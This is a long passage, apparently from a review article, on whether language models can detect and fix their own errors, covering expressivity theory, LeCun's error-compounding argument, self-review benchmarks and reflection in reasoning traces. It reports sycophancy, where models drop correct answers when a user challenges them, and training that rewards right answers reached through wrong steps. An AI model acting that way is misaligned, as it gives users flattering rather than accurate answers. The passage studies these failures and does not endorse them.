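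Most complexity theorists believe that the cup problem lies outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that it is still unknown whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The theorems also concern problems of unlimited length, so a large model might follow 20 rearrangements in one pass and fail at 2,000.

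The limit matters less for checking than for solving. If a model has written down the positions of the cups after every move, a network can compare every line with the one before it at the same time. Finding the first wrong line might therefore fit into a single pass. Repairing the record is harder, because every later line depends on the wrong one and must be recomputed in order.

### What written steps add

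When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next pass. The number of steps it can take in sequence is then limited by how much it writes instead of by its number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute, and the middle column of the table shows the rough scale.

| Written steps | For a 1,000-token problem | What a transformer can solve |
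|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little more than with none |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of internal states, such as the 120 arrangements of five cups |
| Polynomial | A million, if the number is squared | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof also addresses a problem relevant to revision. A Turing machine changes the symbols on its tape, but a transformer can't change anything it has written. In the proof, the transformer instead keeps a log in which each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves to get that position, then looks up the latest symbol written there.

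The lookup has to be exact, but attention computes averages. At step i, the network has the position x only as the fraction x/i, so the same position gives a different number at each step. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by forming the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescaling it to length 1. The rescaling cancels the factor 1/i, and the inner product of two such vectors is 1 only if their positions are the same.

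A model that can't erase what it has written can therefore still revise it, because later entries can take precedence over earlier ones. A person does the same by writing "correction: 68, not 58" in a logbook.

The construction uses an idealised kind of attention and slightly changes the standard design. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result by Jiang and colleagues, who proved that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of written steps. Li and colleagues had already shown that a transformer with fixed precision and T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

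Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four kinds of problem. One, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. The others were combining permutations (the cup problem), squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a circuit. Without written steps, the networks needed a great many layers for these three or failed altogether, but with them they succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers. This matches the theory well, although the networks had large amounts of artificial training data for each task.

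According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without writing anything, can do any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. The words themselves are therefore not essential, as long as each round can use the results of earlier rounds. A model that writes "wait, let me check" gains a lot of computation if it then recalculates line by line, but only the few passes needed to write the phrase if it goes straight to an answer.

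### Whether errors must pile up

A well-known argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun suggests that long chains of steps will make matters worse. The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, whose title means that autoregressive models always err, reproduces the posts in which he set it out. Let e be the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

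(1 − e)^n

If e = 0.01 and n = 500, this is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Better training can reduce e, but halving it only about doubles the length of text a model can produce with the same chance of success. LeCun concludes that models should stop generating text token by token. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) describes one alternative, a model that gives a single score to a whole text instead of choosing one token at a time. But turning these scores into probabilities requires adding up the scores of all possible texts, which is not feasible.

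The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that no error can be corrected. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

Suppose it can. Let r be the probability that a text which has gone wrong gets back on track at the next token. If p is the probability of being on track now, the probability one token later is

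p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

This settles at r / (r + e). With e still at 0.01 and r at 0.20, that is 0.20 / 0.21, or about 95%. It is close to that after 20 tokens and stays there at 500 or 5,000. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero.

The chance of writing 500 tokens without a slip is still 0.7%, while 95% is the chance of being on track at any given point, including the end. For a reasoning model, only the end may matter, because a slip in the third line does no harm if the tenth line corrects it. If a model has to write a long program with no chance to go back, LeCun's number is the relevant one.

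The value 0.20 is only an illustration. At 0.01, the long-run figure falls to 50%, and at 0.001 it is about 9%. Experiments that plant errors in a model's working can measure how often real models recover. Miranda (2026) argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if a model of recoverable errors fits the data better, LeCun's algebra is still correct but describes a different system from the one people run. Miranda is discussing systems guided by a verifier, where some of the recovery comes from external feedback. Recovery in such systems would count against LeCun's forecast but wouldn't show that models can find their own mistakes.

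Supporters of the argument expect r to be small because, they say, a mistake takes the text outside the training distribution and so makes the next mistake more likely. They argue that to learn to recover, a model would need a huge collection of its own mistakes followed by corrections, which nobody is likely to write. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that unusual text need not be incoherent or false. A better reply is that reinforcement learning has a model make millions of its own mistakes and rewards the attempts that still end correctly.

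The formula is circular as evidence that models can't reflect. Its conclusion that long answers almost always fail depends on setting r to zero, and the dispute about revision is over whether r is zero.

### What a network can represent and what it learns

A proof that no transformer can solve a problem in one pass holds however the transformer is trained. The positive results are weaker because they show only that some set of weights would carry out a procedure, not that training would find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal give this caveat about their own theorems, and Kolaitis and Sengupta consider linking such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

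It is much easier to prove that a model can learn a task when the training data includes the intermediate steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) cites two such results. Malach (2023) proved that simple next-token predictors can learn any Turing machine in a standard theoretical setting, which is not true of models trained to give only the final answer. Wies and colleagues (2022) showed that some problems that take exponential time to learn from answers alone take only polynomial time when the steps are supplied. But complete worked solutions are expensive to produce, and developers often reward only the final answer.

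Barzilai and colleagues ask when a reward of this kind leads to the right steps. In their mathematical model, the network already has a set of skills and has to choose one at each step. Whether training makes a choice more or less common depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(correct answer | the model uses the skill here) / P(correct answer | it does not)

Training reinforces the skill if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. Suppose the skill is rechecking the previous line, and the model reaches the right answer in 60% of attempts with a recheck and 50% without. Then ρ is 1.2, and training will make rechecking more common. A model that is bad at checking might spoil more correct lines than it fixes wrong ones, and the same training would then teach it not to check.

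Barzilai and colleagues prove that if the correct skill has a clear enough advantage at every step, training finds the whole sequence in a number of rounds that grows with the square of its length. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long, or training can settle on worse steps. A poor starting model can be enough to cause this, even when the correct sequence is very simple. Training can also reward a correct answer reached through incorrect steps, because a later step may by chance make up for an earlier mistake.

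Other recent results also come with conditions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that rewarding final answers leads transformers to reason step by step, but only with the right training data. When several procedures would solve the problem, training tends towards the most efficient one, though this depends on the data. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) concerns reasoning that carries over to longer problems, which a model would need in order to check work longer than any it was trained on.

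Barzilai and colleagues' model also assumes that the language model already has the skills. In their model, training can make the language model recheck more often or at better moments, but it can't improve the check. If pretraining hasn't given the language model a usable way to tell a right line from a wrong one, the reward has no checking skill to select.

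## Tests that ask a model to review its own answer

One way to test whether a model can check its own answers is to ask it to review them. In the usual experiment, the model answers a set of questions, and researchers then show it each answer again with an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer". The model then keeps or changes the answer. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction if the answers improve without external feedback.

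### How a good reviewer can lower the score

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 6 correct answers and loses 8, so its score falls to 78, even though it was three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. To raise its score, it would have to correct more than 40% of the wrong answers.

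Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If a is the share of first answers that are right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × spoil rate

If a model's first answers are right a fraction a of the time, review raises its score only if the repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is more than a / (1 − a) times the spoil rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). That multiple is 1 for a model that starts at 50%, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so it is harder for review to help a model that starts with a higher score.

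When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reviewed its answers to BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, its score fell from 89%. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but it had so many more right answers that it spoiled 159 and corrected 122. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### The hopeful results of 2023

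*Self-Refine* was one of two methods published in March 2023 that made self-review popular. It uses three prompts to have one model draft an answer, give feedback on it and revise it, with no training. The feedback and revision steps repeat until a stopping condition is met. In one example, the model's feedback is that a chat reply about table tennis gives no information about the game, and the revision adds some. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, report an average gain of 20% from the method, but only a modest gain on mathematics.

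*Reflexion* (2023) presents a method for agents, which are language models that act in a series of steps. After an attempt, the model turns a signal of success or failure into a written summary, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The paper reports gains of 22 percentage points over 12 rounds on AlfWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), 20 points on questions that require combining several facts, and up to 11 points on Python programming. But the signal comes from the environment, so the model doesn't have to detect its own failures.

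### What happened without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, removed that signal. Their models answered, reviewed the answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

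| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After one review | After two | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every score fell. On a third benchmark, HotpotQA, GPT-4's score stayed at 49% after one review and dropped to 43% after the second, but the test used only 100 questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

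GPT-3.5 probably collapsed on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options in that benchmark often look somewhat relevant, and asking a model to find problems implies that there are some. The default prompt for Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo was fairer because it said that the answer could be correct or incorrect, but Llama 2 still lost 18.5 points on GSM8K. With a prompt to verify the answer and explain, Llama 2 lost only 4 points in the first round, and GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point, which is a single question out of 200. Better wording prevented much of the loss, but no wording that Huang and colleagues tried raised the scores.

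### Where the earlier gains had come from

Huang and colleagues traced several of the successes of 2023 to how researchers set up the experiments. In some, the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model had the right answer. The model therefore couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one, so its score couldn't fall. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key this way, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, whereas without the key it fell to 41.8%. GPT-4's score on HotpotQA rose from 49% to 59% with the key.

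Even a system with no judgement would improve under this rule. A program that guesses at random among four options and never repeats a rejected guess would score 25% at first, 50% after one round and 75% after two.

A second problem is that one round of review takes three calls to the model, and extra calls can raise a score even when the model never detects a mistake. In a method called self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. This works when the wrong answers are scattered, so that the right answer is the most common one. A fair test of review therefore compares it with repeated sampling that uses the same number of calls.

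Huang and colleagues compared voting with a form of mutual review in which several copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% on GSM8K and a vote among independent answers scored 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. They didn't run the same test on a single model reviewing its own answer, but their other results suggest that voting would have done better there too. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after a review that took three calls, while an earlier version of the model scored 82.5% with a vote among three answers.

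Huang and colleagues also found a case in which the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt should have included. *Self-Refine* had asked models to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, but had not made clear that they had to use all of them. In the review, it asked which words were missing, and the share of words used rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt and 75.1% after a review.

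### Finding a mistake and fixing it

When a review fails, the model may have missed the mistake, or it may have found the mistake but been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated the two. They collected 2,186 step-by-step answers from Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first logical mistake in each. In one, the model is putting four words in alphabetical order and, after comparing "phone" with "ponderosa", leaves "hypochlorite" out of the list. The mistakes are unambiguous enough that annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where they were.

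GPT-4, the best of five models, found the exact step with the mistake, or recognized that there was none, in 53% of cases. More careful checking didn't reliably help. When GPT-4 had to reason about every step, it reached 91% on puzzles about shuffled objects but 10% on logical deduction. Across the models, closer checking produced more false alarms on reasoning that contained no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check gives a model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

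One test of repair gave PaLM 2 the location of its mistake. Software deleted the faulty step, had the model rewrite it with more randomness until it came out different, and let the model continue from there. This repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Starting again from a randomly chosen step repaired only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped beyond the benefit of a second try.

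This procedure is "correction" only in a loose sense, because PaLM 2 never saw the faulty step while rewriting it and so didn't have to work out what was wrong. The experiment does show that the model could often replace a bad step with a good one, which makes detection the more likely bottleneck. Whether the procedure helps also depends on the model's starting score. Using the rates measured on the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

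### Changing an answer to please the user

A model may treat an instruction to review its answer as a hint that the answer is wrong. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested this in *Are You Sure?* (2023). In their FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer without giving a reason. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

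| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| The user claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" doubled the number of changed answers, though the added words give no information about the question. Some weight on disagreement is reasonable, since people who object often have a reason, but the models gave it far too much. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's apparent view at the expense of accuracy. Laban and colleagues cut one small model's drop in accuracy by 60% by training it on artificial examples of such conversations, so training could change at least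 part of this behavior.

The same data contain a sign of error detection, even though scores fell. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its score still fell by 6.4 points because 88% of its initial answers were right, nearly eight times as many as were wrong. GPT-4 may simply have been less confident in its wrong answers, as Laban and colleagues suggest, rather than having found particular faults in them. But a model that changed its answers only to please the user would have abandoned right and wrong ones equally often.

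### Moral self-correction

Reviews on request work better when the instruction states a standard that the answer should meet. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked three small models questions about people from different social groups, with text that didn't contain the answer. The only unbiased reply was that the answer is unknown. One model, Mistral-7B, gave that reply to 58.6% of the questions about age. After repeated instructions not to rely on stereotypes, it did so for 87.0%, and for 99.3% when it also wrote out its reasoning.

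Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models could tell that their answers had improved. In a separate test on toxic language, they showed a model two of its replies from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. The models chose correctly less often than they had succeeded in making their replies less toxic. On stereotypes, revising its answers made Mistral-7B worse at naming the stereotyped group for four of the six kinds of bias examined. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models correct themselves without being sensitive to the moral difference between their replies.

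This result is a reason to be cautious about high scores after review, because a model could reach 99.3% just by learning from the instruction that "unknown" is the safe reply. But "not innate" is too broad a conclusion. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and naming a stereotyped group is a different task from avoiding a stereotype. The models were also asked only to follow a principle that someone else supplied. They didn't have to judge whether it was a good one, which is the kind of moral reflection Chomsky and colleagues had in mind.

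### Breaking the same rule twice

Most of these tests use questions with a single right answer. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, October 2025) used a task with many acceptable answers but definite rules. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to write four trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a familiar question from this test, the test-taker has to find the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, when buying both comes to $1.10. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy a published item.

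At first, 23% of the questions were valid. The models then explained why the others had failed, wrote themselves advice and tried again, which brought the total to 44%. The total rose from 17% to 28% when they had to invent the questions, and from 29% to 60% when they could look for existing trick questions from outside the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% broke the same rule as before. In one example, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it wasn't in the test, and gave the same justification for the same riddle on its second attempt.

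The 85% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a few kinds of failure were so common that about 75% of repeated failures would have matched by chance. The rise to 44% is also less impressive than it sounds. The models retried only the questions they had failed, so the score could not fall, and telling them which ones they had failed was external feedback. Another attempt at every failed question, with the original 23% chance of success, would have raised the total to about 41%. The same calculation gives 31% for invented questions, where the models did slightly worse, and 49% for questions they could look up, where they did clearly better.

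Weatherhead and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own comparison. Telling a model only to replace the failed questions worked about as well as having it follow its own keywords or step-by-step instructions. Only written explanations did better overall, and in six of the eight models that advantage wasn't statistically significant. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. But the study ran only eight sessions per model, and the judges were language models whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders.

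### Repeating the tests on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran the basic design on newer models and mostly found gains. The largest gains were on satisfiability puzzles (SAT), in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula is true. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked just by substituting the values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 61% to 83%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%.

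Results were much less clear on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions whose answers are hard to check. The table gives repair and spoil rates calculated from the shares that Stav and colleagues published.

| Model | SAT: wrong answers repaired | SAT: right answers spoiled | Humanity's Last Exam: repaired | Humanity's Last Exam: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
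| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Haiku gave up 77% of its right answers on the exam, but its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It had so few right answers to lose that even a very poor review could raise its score. A change in score, in either direction, is therefore not proof of how well a model checks its answers.

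If a model simply answered again with the same accuracy, it would correct about as many answers as it made wrong. Haiku came close to this on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, where it corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong. On SAT, it corrected 17.9% and made none wrong, which is hard to explain unless its revisions depended on whether its first solution worked. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with repeated sampling using the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

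The effect of review also depends on the task in open models. Zhang examined 29 of them and found that review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The biggest gain on GSM8K, from 17% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, may be partly due to a low starting score, since an older but larger Llama model scored 62% on the same benchmark in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Zhang also warns that the records behind some of the results are incomplete.

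The 2023 finding that review lowered every model's score has not held up in repeat tests. Review without feedback is still unreliable and can lower scores substantially, particularly on questions where checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. None of the repeat tests included the strongest models available by autumn 2026.

### Why a failed review may say little about the model

Wan and colleagues' results show how much the effect of a review can depend on the prompt. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 85% of the games at first, but only 52% after a review with the Self-Refine prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 87% to 0% with another method, in which it wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions and used the failed items as feedback. o3-mini can hardly have lost the ability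 to recognise a correct solution, so the procedure must have caused the drop.

In Wan and colleagues' own method, the model restates the problem as a general template, with its variables and constraints, before it answers again. DeepSeek-R1 then scored 86% in the Game of 24, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 39% to 88%. The method also matched or beat voting among three or five answers. Because the model analyses the task instead of criticising its first answer, the improvement may come from a better second attempt and not from noticing a fault. Still, testing these models only with the Self-Refine prompts would have underestimated them.

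Deference can make a model's review lower its accuracy, just as a poor prompt can. Zhang tried five review instructions on 11 models while keeping their first answers to BoolQ the same. All five lowered accuracy on average, the neutral one least, and more forceful instructions to switch made more right answers wrong than they corrected. A model that treats a request to check its answer as a request to change it will do badly even if it can tell which answers are right.

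A strong model may also have checked its work before giving its first answer. Another check is then unlikely to catch the remaining mistakes, because the model's earlier checks missed them. Stav and colleagues offer this as one explanation for Gemini Pro's small gains. The explanation would also fit a finding by Li (2026), cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are deeper. In Zhang's data, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly. It then corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong. Any useful rethinking it did on those problems would have to be in the working it wrote before its first answer.

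## Observed reflection in the traces of reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had begun to reconsider its own working within its reasoning trace, without being taught or asked to. The report revived the question of whether language models revise for a reason. Researchers could now read the traces and count how often a passage beginning with "wait" changed anything.

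### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a pretrained model and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The prompt told the model only to reason first and answer afterwards. It made 16 attempts at each question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer, or code that passed its test cases, and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Training favoured the attempts that did better than the others at the same question:

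advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training did not reward checking in itself. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer.

The model produced the "aha moment" partway through training, while solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It had squared both sides twice to get an equation with an x⁴ term when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start.

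This example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The published excerpt omits some lines and stops before the model reaches an answer. The algebra before "Wait" is correct, and the lines after it square the same equation in the same way. The excerpt shows that the model started over, but not that it had found a mistake or that starting over helped.

DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "however". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training, though longer responses would contain more of these words anyway. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more common after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length, and responses suddenly became longer, which may explain part of the increase.

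According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like after peer review, but by then the idea had spread. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that several projects trained small models in the same way within days and all reported aha moments. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the model R1-Zero was trained from already reflected to some extent and that R1-Zero did so more often, but that responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

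### What happens after a first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer within the trace and then keep writing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what the extra text does. They had a language model mark every point in a trace where a candidate answer appeared. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the first candidate would be 398 and the second 408.

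They applied this to eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, collecting 3,427 traces from each on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures may understate how useful reflection is. A good check should confirm a first candidate that is right, and Kang and colleagues' count includes those confirmations. Suppose a model's first candidate is right 80% of the time and its final answer 82.5% of the time. Reflection has changed few answers but removed one in eight errors. The method also misses any correction made before the first candidate. If the model had miscalculated 17 × 4 and fixed it before adding up, the fix would have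 counted as ordinary reasoning.

Much of the checking still seems unnecessary. When Kang and colleagues stopped traces early, once a few plausible answers had appeared, the models used 24.5% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by no more than 2.9%.

They also trained two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on traces with six candidates made the models 4.05 points more accurate than training on traces with one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Training on reflective text can therefore improve a model's accuracy without making it much better at correcting itself.

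Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, reached a similar result by sorting 277,534 steps of reasoning into 17 categories, such as checking for errors, explaining the cause of an error and changing strategy. They used a language model to assign nearly all of the labels and compared its labels with human ones. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it turned only five wrong answers into right ones, each time by correcting just the format. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most of these checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

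But one of their examples looks very much like reflective revision, because the trace contains a fault, a diagnosis and a change that follows from the diagnosis. A geometry problem gave the area of a quadrilateral inside a triangle as 288. The model took coordinates from the code for the diagram, and these gave the whole triangle an area of only 81. It wrote that a part could not be larger than the whole, concluded that the diagram used a different scale, and started over. Chen and colleagues call such cases uncommon, and in many of the traces they read, the model restarted without identifying what had gone wrong.

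### Changes of strategy within a trace

A model can also abandon an approach before it reaches any answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched for such shifts in more than a million traces. They used reinforcement learning to train three models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and saved versions at regular intervals. The smallest model worked on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles to free a blocked car. The other two did only the mathematics. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift.

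Their definition of an "aha" moment concerns one problem and one stage of training, k. It has three conditions:

- **Earlier failure:** at every earlier stage i, the model rarely solved the problem, so P_i(correct) < δ₁.
- **Earlier stability:** at every earlier stage, its traces rarely contained a shift, so P_i(shift) < δ₂.
- **A gain:** at stage k, traces with a shift are right more often than traces overall, so P_k(correct | shift) − P_k(correct) > δ₃.

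The three δs are thresholds that the researchers choose. Even with lenient thresholds, these events occurred in only 1.79% of samples. The definition suits a sudden insight of the kind DeepSeek seemed to describe, but it is too strict for reflective revision. A model that had corrected itself on a problem since early in training would fail the second condition, however good its corrections were.

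Shifts of any kind appeared in 6.31% of traces. The smallest model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of instability and not a means of self-correction.

The comparison is misleading because it combines three very different tasks. About 83% of the smallest model's traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. The result changes when the tasks are analyzed separately.

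| Task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift | Difference, allowing for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 |

The crossword result is uncertain, since in another comparison in the same paper, traces with a shift did 6 points worse than traces without one. On MATH-500, the raw gap of 18 points shrinks to 8 when the comparison controls for which problem the model was attempting. More than half of the apparent harm therefore arose because the model changed strategy more often on problems it tended to get wrong anyway.

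### Why reflection goes with failure

The remaining 8 points don't show that changing strategy does harm either. Even on the same problem, some attempts go worse than others, and a model has more reason to change strategy when an attempt is going badly.

Suppose a model attempts the same problem 100 times. In 60 attempts it has no trouble, never changes strategy, and gets the right answer. In the other 40 it runs into trouble. It changes strategy in 10 of these and gets 4 right, and it keeps the same strategy in the other 30 and gets 3 right. Across all 100 attempts, those with a change of strategy are right 40% of the time, and those without are right 70% of the time (63 out of 90). But among the attempts that run into trouble, those with a change of strategy are right 40% of the time, and those without are right only 10% of the time.

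Counting reflection words has the same weakness. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of reflection words that occur in correct responses. For one 7-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, 55.6% of responses on the 2024 AIME were correct, but they contained only 26% of the reflection words. The average wrong response therefore contained about three and a half times as many reflection words as the average correct one.

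Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that ineffective reflection is a serious problem. But hard questions could produce the same figure by causing both long, hesitant traces and wrong answers. The researchers' measure also tends to rise with accuracy, even if the model reflects exactly as before.

Differences in problem difficulty can also make reflection look more helpful than it is. Kang and colleagues found that on easy problems, models reached a first candidate answer earlier in the trace and rechecked their answers more. A study that counts only checks after an answer could therefore find that reflection correlates with success, but this again wouldn't show that reflection helps. A better test compares attempts that contain the same mistake at the same point, which researchers can arrange by inserting the mistake themselves.

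### Making a model reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration themselves. After a first attempt, they queried the model again with an added line telling it to reconsider and think step by step. On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. This figure covers all 320,000 pairs of attempts. The gains were larger in the fifth of cases where the model was most uncertain, meaning that it spread its probabilities more evenly over the possible next tokens. Spontaneous shifts were not reliably helpful even in those cases. On crosswords the added line gained less than half a point, and on Rush Hour almost nothing.

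The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones, but it also turned 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so it corrected 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled 23% of its right ones. These rates leave out any wrong answers that it replaced with different wrong ones. As with other prompted reviews, the gain could simply come from a better second attempt.

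Chen and colleagues asked for a more specific kind of reflection. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had reached a wrong answer and failed to correct it, and cut off the trace after that answer. They then used instructions and examples to prompt the model to explain the cause of the error, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. They could therefore solve most of these problems, but had not done so through their own routine checks.

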